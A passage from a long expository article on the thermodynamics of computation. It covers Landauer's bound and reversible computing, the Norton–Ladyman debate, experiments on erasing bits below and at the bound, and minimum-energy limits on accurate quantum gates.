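Others had come close to the idea. The French mathematician Yves Lecerf described reversible Turing machines in 1963, but he did not consider what they meant for physics, and his work attracted little attention. In 1970 Robert Keyes, who worked with Landauer, remarked that a saved record might allow a machine to reverse its steps, but he thought this impractical for a general-purpose computer. Bennett notes that Keyes did not mention such a machine's ability to clear its own record. When Bennett first explained his idea to Landauer in 1971, Landauer neither understood nor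 believed it, and he took some months to accept it.

### Could a physical machine work this way?

Bennett's theorem removed Landauer's reason for thinking that every computation must produce heat. Physical machines might still have had to produce heat for some other reason, and showing otherwise required describing a machine that could avoid it.

Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli proposed a computer made of colliding balls, in work that included *Conservative Logic* (1982). A ball at a given position on the starting line stands for 1 and a gap for 0. The balls bounce off fixed mirrors and one another, and the pattern in which they cross the finish line gives the answer. If every collision is perfectly elastic, the machine computes at full speed and dissipates no energy. Physicists call such a design ballistic.

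The billiard-ball computer is also too sensitive to errors to be practical. Bennett calculated that each collision roughly doubles any error in the balls' positions and speeds, so an initial error of one part in 10^15 would make their paths unpredictable after a few dozen collisions. Even with perfect aim and apparatus, gravitational changes from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would spoil the calculation within a few hundred collisions. One could keep correcting the balls' motion, but that would dissipate energy.

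Bennett's own designs use the disturbance. In a Brownian computer, named after the random motion of small particles in a fluid, heat jostles the parts backwards and forwards along the path of the computation. A slight push makes forward steps a little more frequent than backward ones. The enzyme RNA polymerase works similarly in cells. It copies genes from DNA into RNA one unit at a time and can run in reverse. In bacteria it dissipates about 20 kT per unit. Bennett calculated that if a chemist brought the ingredients' concentrations close to balance, the enzyme would take about 11 steps forward for every 10 back and dissipate only about 0.1 kT per unit gained. That is roughly a seventh of kT ln 2, the amount von Neumann had assigned to every transmission of a unit of information.

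Using less energy makes the computation slower, because its speed falls in proportion to the driving force. Slow copying is also less accurate. In Bennett's example, a system with a basic error rate of one in ten thousand makes about one error in a thousand when it dissipates 0.1 kT per step, because mistakes keep occurring while the machine moves back and forth. Better hardware can reduce the basic error rate, and Bennett found no thermodynamic limit on how far.

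Some physicists still thought that every operation, reversible or not, had to dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. Wolfgang Porod and three colleagues published *Dissipation in Computation* in *Physical Review Letters* in 1984, and a vigorous debate followed. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2003) argues that explicit designs have largely answered this objection.

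But Landauer acknowledged in 1991 that all of these designs rely on idealisations such as perfectly hard parts or very strong forces, and that any given machine running at a given speed will make some errors. Discarding those errors takes energy in proportion to how often they occur. The designs therefore support the conclusion that a slow and accurate enough machine can use as little energy per step as one likes, but not that it can use none.

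### What remained of the original claims

Brillouin was right that Maxwell's demon cannot beat the second law, but he was wrong about which step must use energy. Bennett showed this with a box that contains a single molecule. The demon slides in a partition, finds out which side the molecule is on, and lets the molecule push a piston outwards, which yields up to kT ln 2 of work. The demon's memory was blank before the measurement and now holds "left" or "right". Filling a blank memory does not merge different states into one, so it can use as little energy as one likes. But to repeat the process, the demon has to make its memory blank again. That merges "left" and "right" into one state and takes at least the kT ln 2 of work that the demon gained.

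Measurement does have to use a minimum amount of energy, as Brillouin argued, if the instrument overwrites an old reading with the new one. Von Neumann's figure is also roughly right for an ordinary computer. Bennett estimated in 1973 that such a machine discards about one bit per logical operation, which makes kT ln 2 an approximate minimum for each. The original bound therefore holds for erasure, and people applied it to all of computing because they assumed that a computer must discard its records.

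The mistake in Landauer's 1961 paper was in its list of alternatives, so a reader could have checked the entropy calculation line by line without finding it. Landauer had shown that keeping every record was impractical and that erasing records produced heat, but he had not shown that these were the only choices. There turned out to be a third option, which in theory needs only a few times as many steps and some extra memory to produce exactly the same answer.

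### What engineers have built

For years the only designs for reversible computers were mechanical or chemical, and Landauer searched for a deep reason why nobody had an electrical one, but there was none. As he recounts in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, Konstantin Likharev designed one using superconducting circuits, and in 1992 several engineers presented designs based on CMOS, the usual technology for computer chips. An ordinary CMOS circuit stores electrical energy each time it charges a component and turns that energy into heat when it switches. The new circuits would return most of it to the power supply.

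Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built prototype reversible chips in the 1990s. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), interest faded after 2000 because ordinary chips were improving so quickly that few people saw a need for an alternative. Interest has revived as that progress has slowed. In 2022 Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, calculated how the heat from a reversible computer depends on its speed. Running many reversible chips slowly in parallel can use less energy than running a few fast, so this approach suits work that can be divided among them.

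Earley co-founded Vaire Computing, a London company that tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reported that the chip used about 30 percent less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computation. Ice River combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that raises and lowers the voltage gradually and recovers part of the energy. Michael Frank, who worked on the MIT prototypes and is now at Vaire, says no earlier chip had combined the two. The method is slow, and packing chips more closely could make up for the lost speed, but at a higher cost. Outside engineers expect it to be a long time before the technology is widely used.

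Ordinary chips still use far more energy than Landauer's bound requires. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy use of modern computers at about a billion times the minimum. That estimate dates from around 2012, so the gap is probably smaller now. But if it is anywhere near that large, a chip that avoided only the kT ln 2 for each erased bit would save about a billionth of its energy. Ice River's 30 percent saving must therefore come almost entirely from recovering electrical energy that conventional circuits waste. Reversible logic helps because the circuit keeps the information it needs to undo each step gradually and recover the charge. The chip is good evidence that engineers can save energy by building such circuits, but it uses far too much energy to test whether kT ln 2 is the true minimum for erasing a bit.

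## Whether Landauer's bound is proved and what experiments confirm

Landauer derived his bound from the second law of thermodynamics, so it is no more secure than that law and the assumption that the law governs a single bit. Since the 1990s, philosophers of physics have argued about whether the bound adds anything to the second law, and whether a memory the size of a molecule could come close to the bound. Physicists have measured the heat released by erasing one bit in several kinds of device, and some report less than kT ln 2.

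### A consequence of the second law or a new principle

In 1998 the philosophers John Earman and John Norton posed a dilemma for anyone who uses information theory to explain why Maxwell's demon fails. Norton argues in *Too Good to be True* (2025) that nobody has escaped it.

If the demon is a physical system that obeys the second law, it must create enough entropy somewhere to cancel its gains, whatever it is made of. The second law therefore already ensures that the demon fails, though Landauer's bound may help to locate that entropy. Without assuming that the demon obeys the second law, a proof that it fails needs some other principle connecting information with heat, and Earman and Norton found no independent evidence for such a principle.

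Bennett granted in 2003 that they had made this point "with some justice", and accepted that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. He defended it as a teaching aid because it corrects the old belief that every step of a computation requires a minimum energy. It also helps explain what goes wrong inside Maxwell's demon, which the second law alone doesn't.

Landauer's bound is derived from the second law of thermodynamics, so a device that met all the bound's conditions and still beat it would also violate the second law. The enormous evidence for that law therefore supports the bound too. But the derivation doesn't settle which devices meet the conditions, and much of the later dispute is about that.

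Earman and Norton, for example, described a demon that seems never to erase anything. It checks which side the molecule is on, then follows one routine for left and another for right. Each routine consists of reversible steps and leaves the demon's memory in its starting state. Bennett replied that both routines lead back to the same first instruction, where the demon's state no longer shows which routine it followed, so two histories have merged into one. The bound therefore covers any merging of paths in a program, even if no instruction says "erase".

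James Ladyman and three colleagues published a more general proof in 2007, which Ladyman and Robertson explain in *Landauer Defended* (2013). If a device could erase information while releasing less heat than Landauer's bound requires, it could be combined with a one-molecule gas and some standard idealised operations, such as slowly expanding the gas, to form a cycle whose only effect is to turn heat into work. The second law forbids such a cycle, so the device can't exist.

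Norton objected that the idealised operations by themselves break the second law. They seem to allow someone to detect which side a molecule is on and move it only if it is on the wrong side, which would erase the bit without dissipating heat. Ladyman and Robertson answered that in this procedure the bit controls what happens to itself. A robot carrying it out would first need to store a copy of the bit, and then somebody would have to erase the copy. They compare this to a piece of paper that says "destroy me", which someone has to read before destroying it. Norton (2013), in *Author's Reply to Landauer Defended*, responded that it doesn't matter whether this counts as a "controlled operation", because the permitted steps make it physically possible. Ladyman and Robertson seem to have the stronger argument here, since the robot's copy is as physical as the original. But their proof still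 depends on the idealised operations, which Norton also says are impossible at molecular scale.

Norton (2025) nevertheless arrives at the same number in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*. He considers what he calls strong erasure, which uses one procedure for both values of the bit and leaves the surroundings in the same condition either way. Like Landauer, he counts states, but his derivation doesn't mention information. The laws of mechanics keep the states that started as "left" distinct from those that started as "right". After strong erasure, both sets fit the same large-scale description of the memory and its surroundings, so that description must cover at least as many states as the two sets together. If the two sets are the same size, entropy rises by at least k ln 2.

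The argument applies only if the operation leaves no trace of where the molecule started. If the molecule is in the left or right half of a cylinder, turning the cylinder 90 degrees gives it the same horizontal position in both cases. But its height now depends on which half it started in, so the argument sets no minimum for this operation.

Norton and the defenders of Landauer's principle disagree about bits that are more likely to hold one value than the other. If a bit is 0 in 90% of cases, the usual formula, based on information, gives a minimum of 0.33 kT for erasing it, while Norton's stays at 0.69 kT. The two formulas agree when 0 and 1 are equally likely, so an experiment on a bit with equal odds can't decide between them.

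### The entropy needed to finish a step

Many arguments about the energy used in computing assume that a process can run so slowly, and so close to equilibrium, that it creates almost no entropy. Norton's main objection is that a single molecule in equilibrium with its surroundings doesn't move steadily in any direction.

Norton (2013) illustrates this in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* with a gas of one molecule holding up a piston. The piston must be extremely light for its weight to balance the pressure of the gas. Heat then makes its height vary by as much as its average height. Collisions throw the piston up and down through the whole volume of the gas, which makes a slow, controlled expansion impossible.

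To make the process go forward, the designer has to make the final state more probable than the initial one, which means creating entropy. The amount follows from Boltzmann's relation between entropy and probability:

ΔS = k ln(W₂/W₁).

Here W₂ is the probability that the process is complete and W₁ is the probability that a fluctuation has returned it to its starting point. Odds of 19 to 1 in favour of completion require k ln 19, or about 2.9k, of entropy. Odds of 999 to 1 require about 6.9k. Landauer's bound of 0.69k would give odds of only 2 to 1. Cooling the machine doesn't reduce the entropy required.

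These amounts are trivial for large machines. An energy of 25 kT, the average thermal energy of only ten oxygen molecules, gives odds of about 70 billion to 1. But for a machine built from single molecules, Norton's entropy exceeds Landauer's. A program of a thousand steps, each with odds of 999 to 1, would create about 6,900k of entropy even if it erased nothing. Norton concludes that the minimum depends on the number of steps, not on the program's logic, and that the old belief in a minimum of about kT per step was right.

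That conclusion goes too far if a machine doesn't have to secure each step before taking the next. For Bennett's RNA-copying enzyme, which takes 11 steps forward for every 10 back, Norton's formula gives kT ln(11/10), or about 0.095 kT, almost the same as Bennett's own figure. Bennett and Norton agree on how much energy must be dissipated to achieve given odds of moving forward. They disagree about how high those odds must be, and a machine that can tolerate backward steps needs only a slight forward bias.

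Norton accepts that such a machine saves entropy by turning the whole computation into "one long, slow step", but he denies that it is thermodynamically reversible. He compares its wandering to a gas expanding freely into a larger space, which creates entropy without releasing heat. If the machine wanders over a million equally likely stages, this comparison suggests an entropy increase of k ln 1,000,000, or about 14k, for the entire computation. The machine also needs a final step to trap it when it finishes, but the total is still tiny compared with 0.69k for each of a million steps.

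Ladyman and Robertson (2014), in *Going Round in Circles*, raised four objections to Norton's argument:

- It treats the same state both as a fluctuation away from equilibrium and as an equilibrium state.
- It makes every stage of a reversible process equally likely, whereas the method it uses for calculating fluctuations assumes that they cluster around an average.
- It never uses the premise that the system is small, so it would rule out reversible processes of any size.
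- It assumes that fluctuations alone carry a process forward, when in fact the computing device drives it.

Norton had already accepted that his result applies at every scale, and had explained why nobody notices it in large machines. The clustering objection also looks weak. Fluctuations cluster where the free energy has a minimum, but along a perfectly reversible process it is constant, so no stage is more likely than another. (Free energy is the energy available to do work at a given temperature.)

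The objection about driving is more serious. If a motor sets the position of a piston, a collision with one molecule won't send the piston back to the start. Norton can answer that the motor is also a thermal system and must create entropy to keep turning in the right direction, so using a motor moves the entropy out of the memory without removing it. Ladyman and Robertson concluded only that Norton had not established his result, and allowed that he might be right about fluctuations at microscopic scale.

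*Shakin' All Over* (Myrvold, 2020) proves Landauer's bound without assuming that reversible processes exist. The proof accounts for fluctuations and considers a system manipulated from outside. A later joint note, *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"* (Myrvold and Norton, 2023), explains that Myrvold's and Norton's results are compatible. Myrvold's bound applies to entropy created within the manipulated system and leaves out whatever drives it, while Norton's result covers both. One can therefore accept Landauer's bound for the memory and still expect a complete machine to create more entropy.

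The note did not end the wider dispute. In 2025 Norton still described the field as unsuccessful from the outset. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure*, revived Brillouin's view on quantum grounds. Putting a partition into the box confines the molecule to one half, which spreads out its possible momenta by the uncertainty principle. Kastner calculates that this raises entropy by exactly k ln 2. The result depends on counting only the spread in momentum as thermodynamic entropy, whereas the usual definition also includes position. Physicists who work on erasure mostly take Landauer's bound as settled and study how closely real devices can approach it.

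### What the laboratory tests measured

Antoine Bérut and colleagues published the first direct test in *Nature* in 2012. They used a laser to hold a microscopic glass bead in water, in a trap with two wells that stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead towards one side and raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead to calculate how much heat it gave to the water. The average heat fell towards kT ln 2 as they slowed the erasure.

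In *High-Precision Test of Landauer's Principle in a Feedback Trap* (2014), Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer replaced the double well with a virtual one. A camera followed a bead in water, and a computer applied the electric force that the bead would have felt at each position in a real double well. Slow erasure took an average of about 0.7 kT of work. They also ran a control in which they manipulated the bead similarly but did not reduce the number of states it could be in. When done slowly, this took almost no work, which links the energy used in erasure to the merging of states and not just to moving the bead.

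Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, use a faster memory. It is a cantilever, a tiny flexible beam that vibrates about 1,270 times a second in air. Heat makes its tip move by roughly a nanometre. An electronic controller pulls the tip to the left or right and switches direction whenever the tip crosses the midpoint, which again creates a virtual double well. The controller erases the bit by bringing the two wells together over one second, moving the merged well to the left over another second and then restoring the second well. The average energy needed for erasure, extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, was 1.00 ± 0.02 times Landauer's bound.

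At the end of an erasure, the cantilever's tip would have to be five standard deviations from its average position to be on the wrong side, so the odds are about 3.5 million to 1 in favour of success. By Norton's formula, odds like that require about 15k of entropy, more than 20 times Landauer's figure. The energy Dago and Bellon measured in the cantilever doesn't include this. If the extra entropy exists, it must arise in the electronics that control the cantilever, which is consistent with Myrvold and Norton's joint note.

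Ladyman and Robertson report that Norton criticized the 2012 test for including an unnecessary step that dissipates energy and for not counting the heat from the whole apparatus. The second criticism is correct, but it counts only against the claim that a complete machine can run at the bound. The first raises a more general problem, because in these tests the experimenters let the particle spread over both wells before pushing it to one side, and this spreading already creates k ln 2 of entropy. Showing that this method uses at least kT ln 2 of energy therefore doesn't show that every method must.

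No test of a particular device could show that every device must obey Landauer's bound, just as Brillouin's analysis of one way of measuring could not establish a general limit. A measurement of 0.7 kT refutes the claim that erasing a bit must use 3 kT within the memory itself, but it leaves open whether another device could use less. Dago and Bellon list tests with electrical circuits, small magnets, trapped ions and levitated particles, as well as beads and cantilevers. Repeated failure to beat the bound with such different devices is good inductive evidence for it, but the main reason to think that no device will do better is still the argument from the second law.

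A test in *Nature Physics* in 2025 examined that argument more directly, though it didn't erase a bit. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, Stefan Aimet and colleagues studied ultracold gases of atoms after a sudden change that drove them out of equilibrium. They treated one part of the gas as the system and the rest as its surroundings. If the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium, theory gives an exact equation for how far the heat exceeds Landauer's minimum. The excess, in suitable units, is the sum of two quantities:

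- how strongly the system and the surroundings have become correlated, and
- how far the surroundings have moved from their initial equilibrium.

The bound holds because neither contribution can be negative. The team reconstructed how the state of the gas changed and found that the contributions agreed with calculations from quantum field theory. This supports the reasoning behind the bound in a system with many interacting parts, but the experiment did not test how cheaply anyone could build a memory.

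### Erasing quickly or with some errors

The basic bound assumes perfect erasure and unlimited time. Allowing some errors lowers the minimum. Neuser, Xuereb and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum vs Classical Erasure*, give the least heat for erasing an evenly random bit with a probability of success F as

kT[ln 2 + F ln F + (1 − F) ln(1 − F)].

The minimum is zero when F is one half, because the bit is then as random as before, and kT ln 2 when F is 1. The table compares this formula with Norton's, with his entropies multiplied by the temperature.

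| Probability of success | Landauer's minimum with errors allowed | Norton's figure for completing a step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | 0.06 kT | 0.69 kT |
| 95% | 0.49 kT | 2.9 kT |
| 99.9% | 0.685 kT | 6.9 kT |

As reliability increases, Norton's figure grows without limit, but Landauer's minimum never exceeds 0.69 kT. Landauer's formula applies to reducing the number of states a memory might be in, and Norton's applies to preventing the whole process from going backwards.

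Practical constraints can also make the heat in the memory's surroundings grow without limit. Neuser and colleagues show that if the designer can use only one control frequency, such as that of a single laser, the heat from erasing a quantum bit becomes infinite as F approaches 1. Reaching Landauer's bound would take unlimited time, energy or control complexity. They also find that an ordinary bit has an advantage over a quantum one because it can consist of many parts, such as the spins in a magnetic region of a hard drive, with the majority determining its value. Cooling all the parts slightly at the same time is enough to erase it accurately, whereas a single quantum bit needs many rounds of cooling.

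Faster erasure also takes more energy. In Dago and Bellon's cantilever, the excess over the bound is inversely proportional to the duration. With one second for each of the two main stages it is about 0.002 kT, but with 25 milliseconds it would be about 0.09 kT, or 13% of the bound. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control*, studied erasure so fast that the bound itself hardly matters. They assumed that the designer can only tilt the double well and change the height of its barrier. For a fixed probability of success, the minimum work is then inversely proportional to the time allowed. A designer who could reshape the wells freely would need less work, and about half as much when success is almost certain.

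These results are more useful to an engineer than the original bound, because a useful memory must erase a bit in finite time. They also depend on more assumptions, such as which controls the designer has. A better method of control could therefore lower these minimums without violating Landauer's bound.

### Erasures below the bound

The reported erasures that used less than kT ln 2 depart from one of the bound's premises. One premise is that the memory starts in equilibrium, apart from the barrier that keeps its two values separate. A memory that starts out of equilibrium can hold extra free energy, which the erasure can use. Dago and Bellon cite an experiment that did this with a levitated particle. The second law allows it because preparing the particle in that state took energy, which is left out when only the energy used during the erasure is counted.

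Another premise is that the surroundings are an ordinary heat bath at a fixed temperature. Theorists have suggested that the minimum could fall to zero with a squeezed bath, a specially prepared quantum bath. Such a bath is out of equilibrium, so it can supply free energy too.

Dago and Bellon's 2026 experiment produced a similar effect with an ordinary bath by changing the controller. The controller switched wells when the cantilever's tip was about a sixth of a nanometre past the midpoint, rather than exactly at it. Each delayed switch took a little energy out of the cantilever and cooled it. Slow erasure then used an average of 0.54 kT, 78% of the bound at room temperature. This matches kT ln 2 if T is a suitable average of the cantilever's own, lower temperature during the erasure. When the controller switched early, the cantilever warmed and erasure used about 30% more than the bound.

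The controller was acting as a Maxwell's demon. To delay the switch in the right direction, it had to store which well the tip had come from. That record is part of the memory, but the 78% figure covers only the cantilever's energy. Dago and Bellon conclude that the second law and Landauer's bound both stand. In their extreme case, the delay is so long that the tip would stay in its original well until the controller switched to a single well. The measured work would be zero, but the controller would have erased its own record of the bit, which takes at least kT ln 2 of energy.

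## How the energy bound on accurate quantum gates was disputed and partly avoided

Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, but an accurate operation on a quantum computer seems to need a minimum energy even if it erases nothing. Several physicists concluded this around 2002 by calculating how a pulse of light acts on an atom. The dispute that followed was mainly about whether their model of the light fits an atom in a laser beam.

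A quantum bit, or qubit, has two basic states, 0 and 1, such as the lower and upper energy levels of an atom. It can also be in a superposition, which combines the two. Physicists picture the possible states as points on a sphere, with 0 at one pole, 1 at the other and the equal superpositions on the equator. An elementary operation, or gate, rotates this sphere. A NOT gate is a half-turn that exchanges the poles, and a quarter-turn can take the qubit from a pole to the equator.

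A control pulse, a short burst of laser light or microwaves, usually performs the rotation. The pulse's strength and duration set the angle, and its phase (the timing of its oscillations) sets the axis. Because the pulse consists of photons, quantum mechanics doesn't allow its photon number and phase to both be exact. Engineers normally neglect this limit and treat the pulse as a classical wave with an exact strength and phase.

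### Why a finite pulse leaves an error

Vuglar and Gea-Banacloche (2024), in *Recycling of a quantum field and optimal states for single-qubit rotations*, give a simple example in which a pulse of exactly *n* photons is used to turn an atom from its lower level to an equal superposition of its lower and upper levels. Energy is conserved, so the pulse has *n* − 1 photons left if the atom ends up in the upper level, and *n* if it ends up in the lower. The pulse therefore carries a record of the atom's level, which leaves the atom by itself in a random mixture of the two levels instead of a superposition. The gate error, the probability that the operation gives the wrong result, is one half, however large *n* is.

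A pulse with an uncertain number of photons does much better, because a single missing photon is then hard to detect. Light from an ideal laser is in a coherent state, in which the number of photons has an average of n̄ and a spread of √n̄. If n̄ is 10,000, the spread is 100, and losing one photon hardly changes the pulse. But the same spread makes the pulse's strength slightly uncertain, and its phase is uncertain too. The qubit may turn a little too far, or around slightly the wrong axis. The probability of error is proportional to the square of these deviations, which makes it inversely proportional to n̄. For the quarter-turn,

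ε ≈ π²/(64n̄) + 1/(16n̄) ≈ 0.22/n̄,

where the first term comes from the uncertain number of photons and the second from the uncertain phase. Halving the error takes twice as many photons.

### The bounds and their premises

In 2002 Masanao Ozawa derived a limit of this kind from conservation laws. If a gate changes a qubit's energy or angular momentum, its control needs roughly 1/ε photons, or similar particles, to keep the gate error below ε. For photons of angular frequency ω, that is an energy of about ħω/ε, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The same year the physicist Julio Gea-Banacloche, in *Minimum energy needed to perform a quantum logical gate*, proposed a bound for gates in general:

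E ≳ ħ/(εT),

where T is the time the gate takes.

Ozawa's reasoning starts from the record in the photon example. Unless the control holds an uncertain amount of the conserved quantity, its final state will reveal what happened to the qubit. *Gate fidelity of arbitrary single-qubit gates constrained by conservation laws* (Karasawa, Gea-Banacloche and Ozawa, 2008) extended the result to every gate on one qubit. It assumes that the qubit and the control start out uncorrelated, and that the total of some quantity across the two is exactly conserved. The minimum error then depends on how uncertain the control's share of that quantity is. For a quarter-turn with a coherent pulse, the formula gives a minimum error of about 1/(64n̄). This is less than a tenth of the error calculated above, so the limit is fairly loose.

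When energy is the conserved quantity, their main formula gives a lower bound of zero on the error of a NOT gate. The formula therefore can't rule out a perfect NOT gate, but this doesn't show that one exists, and they derived a second bound to cover the case. By contrast, conservation laws put no limit on how accurately the states of two qubits can be swapped.

Gea-Banacloche wanted a bound that didn't depend on conservation laws. He therefore chose a gate on two qubits that changes neither their energy nor their angular momentum. It reverses the sign of the quantum state when both qubits are 1 and otherwise does nothing. His informal argument runs as follows:

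1. To reverse the sign in time T, the interaction between the qubits and the control needs a strength of about πħ/T, measured as an energy.
2. The interaction also acts back on the control and shifts its energy by about the same amount, but only when both qubits are 1.
3. The control must end up in nearly the same state either way, or it will carry a record of the qubits.
4. The shift must therefore be no more than about a fraction ε of the control's energy, which makes that energy at least about ħ/(εT).

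He called the bound a postulate and the paper a work in progress. He supported the bound with calculations for light pulses and for colliding particles, and looked for ways around it himself.

One premise of the bound is that the interaction is off before and after the gate. Gea-Banacloche gave a counterexample in which the interaction is always on. A control with exactly *n* photons acts on the qubits at a steady rate, and after the right time the sign has reversed without error, however little energy the control has. The drawback is that nothing stops the interaction at that moment.

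Ozawa's bound has a different gap, because it applies only to gates that change a conserved quantity. Gea-Banacloche pointed out that designers can store one logical qubit in three physical ones, using two joint states with the same energy and angular momentum. A gate that turns one state into the other needs no exchange of either quantity, so the conservation laws alone don't restrict it. Some designers already had other practical reasons to use such encodings.

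The calculations also assumed a coherent control pulse. A squeezed pulse has less uncertainty in one property and more in another, which helps if the gate depends mainly on the less uncertain one. Gea-Banacloche estimated that squeezing might reduce the minimum energy from about ħω/ε to 2ħω/√ε. For an error of one in ten thousand, that would be about 200 photons instead of 10,000. He then argued that a squeezed pulse needs a sharply defined frequency and must therefore last longer, which seemed to bring back the original bound of ħ/(εT). He was not sure of this and asked for a more careful study.

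### Itano's objection

The strongest criticism was of a premise that Gea-Banacloche had not listed. Itano (2003), in *Comment on "Some implications of the quantum nature of laser fields for quantum computations"*, objected to Gea-Banacloche's use, in an earlier paper, of the Jaynes–Cummings model, in which an atom exchanges photons with a single mode, or pattern of oscillation, of the light. The model suits an atom in a small mirrored cavity, where an emitted photon stays nearby and the atom can reabsorb it. In free space the photon flies off, possibly in another direction, and doesn't come back.

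Itano found that the model has an odd consequence, which he called the beam area paradox. The model's predicted error depends on the total number of photons in the pulse. Widening the beam while keeping the light at the atom equally bright would add photons and so lower the predicted error, even though the extra photons pass nowhere near the atom.

Itano preferred an exact result that B. R. Mollow published in 1975, which shows that a coherent pulse has the same effect on an atom as a classical wave combined with the vacuum, the light field in its lowest-energy state. The vacuum causes spontaneous emission, in which an atom in the upper level drops to the lower one and gives off a photon. A classical wave can't carry a record of the atom's state, so on this account spontaneous emission causes all the error. Itano concluded that the quantum nature of the pulse adds no further error, and that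 a short enough gate can make the error as small as one likes.

In *Reply to "Comment on 'Some implications of the quantum nature of laser fields'"*, Gea-Banacloche tested his estimate against Silberfarb and Deutsch's model of an atom in free space. For a NOT gate on an atom in its lower level, their model gave an error of 0.93/n̄, while his original cavity model had given 0.62/n̄. The cavity model had the details wrong, but its estimate was off by only a factor of 1.5.

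He also explained the paradox. A wider beam has a more precise direction, so a smaller share of the atom's spontaneous emission goes in that direction. This reduces the error due to the beam itself but not the total error, because the atom also emits in all the other directions. The total error is 0.93/n̄′, where n̄′ is the number of photons that pass through an area around the atom smaller than a square wavelength. Widening the beam at constant brightness doesn't change this error.

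Itano's suggestion of a shorter gate also leads to an energy bound. If the gate takes a tenth of the time, the probability of spontaneous emission falls to a tenth, but the light has to turn the qubit ten times as fast. That requires ten times the amplitude, and so a hundred times the power. Because the pulse lasts a tenth as long, it uses ten times the energy. The error can be made as small as one likes, but the energy required grows in inverse proportion to the error.

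Itano's argument also called into question a separate paper by van Enk and Kimble, who published a reply with the same title. They answered that Mollow's method changes the description of the light, and that the atom is slightly entangled with the beam when the description is changed back. (Two systems are entangled when neither has a definite quantum state of its own, like the atom and the pulse in the photon example.) They had set out to calculate only the effect of this entanglement, and had found it much smaller than the effect of spontaneous emission, but not zero.

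Each side conceded some points. Van Enk and Kimble agreed that a single-mode model can't be correct once it has to include spontaneous emission. Gea-Banacloche admitted that he had at first dismissed the area paradox too casually, and that his minimum was too low for an atom in a laser beam, perhaps by a large factor. Itano conceded that counting only the photons near the atom appeared to give the right order of magnitude, though he suspected Gea-Banacloche of choosing the definition of n̄′ to get the result he wanted.

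Two years later Gea-Banacloche, in *Note on "Hyperfine coherence in the presence of spontaneous photon scattering"*, summed up the outcome, leaving out numerical factors, as

ε ≥ 1/n̄′ ≥ 1/n̄.

He agreed that, for a coherent pulse, the error he had calculated is part of the error from spontaneous emission. Itano was therefore right that the model didn't fit an atom in free space. But the model had left out sources of error, so correcting it raised the minimum energy. Showing that a bridging assumption is false doesn't establish whether the bound will rise or fall.

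The 2005 note also considered a new possible exception to the bound. Ozeri and colleagues had found a way to drive an atom through two upper levels at once so that most of the photons it scattered did no harm. Gea-Banacloche calculated that the interference responsible for this also slows the gate, so the laser must be stronger and the error is again at least about 1/n̄′. He knew of no counterexample to the general bound at the time.

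### Sharing a pulse and restoring it

A pulse of 10,000 photons gives up at most about one of them in a gate, so it seems wasteful to throw the rest away. Gea-Banacloche and Ozawa studied whether one pulse could serve many qubits and concluded that "minimum energy pulses for quantum logic cannot be shared". As Vuglar and Gea-Banacloche state the result, if one pulse of n̄ photons gives N atoms a quarter-turn each, then for some starting states the total error is at least

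(1/4) × N²/(2N(N + 1) + 4n̄).

With 10,000 photons, the minimum error is about 6.2 × 10^-6 for one atom and 6.2 × 10^-4 for ten atoms sharing the pulse. That is 6.2 × 10^-5 per atom, ten times the minimum for one atom alone. To bring it back down, the shared pulse would need about ten times as many photons, which is what ten separate pulses would use. The total error grows this quickly because the atoms' errors aren't independent. If the pulse is slightly too strong, it turns every atom too far.

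Ikonen, Salmilehto and Möttönen (2016), in *Energy-Efficient Quantum Computing*, first worked out how good a fresh pulse can be. They used the Jaynes–Cummings model and averaged the error over all starting states of the qubit. For a NOT gate with a coherent pulse they found

ε = (4 + π²)/(24n̄) ≈ 0.58/n̄.

An error of 10^-4 therefore requires 13.87/(24 × 10^-4), or about 5,800 photons. They then found that the best possible state of the pulse is slightly squeezed, with an error of π/(6n̄), which lowers the requirement to about 5,200 photons. In this model, squeezing saves about 9% of the energy, and the error remains inversely proportional to n̄.

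For a superconducting qubit with a frequency of 6 gigahertz, 5,800 photons carry about 2.3 × 10^-20 joules. If the gate takes 20 nanoseconds, Gea-Banacloche's general bound of ħ/(εT) is only 5 × 10^-23 joules, about 440 times less. This kind of gate needs far more energy than the general bound because the pulse oscillates many times during the gate.

Ikonen and colleagues also examined whether the minimum energy matters in practice. They considered a quantum computer that factorises a 2,000-bit number, which on an earlier estimate would need about 200 million physical qubits. With a gate error of 0.1%, which takes only a tenth as many photons, the smallest possible pulses would release about 20 microwatts in the coldest part of the machine. The best refrigerators could remove about 10 microwatts at that part's temperature, a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Typical real pulses used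 about a hundred times the minimum energy. A machine with fewer qubits would produce less heat, but at this size the limit was close enough to affect the design.

Their solution was to repair the pulse between gates with the help of extra qubits that hold no data. Each cycle has three stages:

1. The pulse performs a gate on a data qubit, which slightly changes the pulse's energy and phase.
2. The pulse then meets several helper qubits in turn. Each starts on the equator of the sphere, and the pulse should give it a half-turn to the opposite point of the equator.
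3. The machine resets the helpers, and the pulse goes on to the next data qubit.

The helpers work because their errors compensate for errors in the pulse. If the pulse has too little energy, it doesn't turn a helper far enough, so the helper ends up slightly closer to its lower level and the energy it loses goes into the pulse. If the pulse has too much energy, the helper absorbs some of the excess.

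In simulations with perfectly prepared helpers, a single pulse could perform any number of gates. The error settled at a level that approached that of a fresh pulse as the number of helpers increased. Without helpers, the error eventually reached one half. Preparing the helpers also takes energy, so Ikonen and colleagues added a second circulating pulse to prepare and reset them. In this complete version, errors build up slowly, and the operator has to replace the pulses before the errors get too large. By then the pulses have performed so many gates that the energy per gate is orders of magnitude below the minimum for pulses that are used once.

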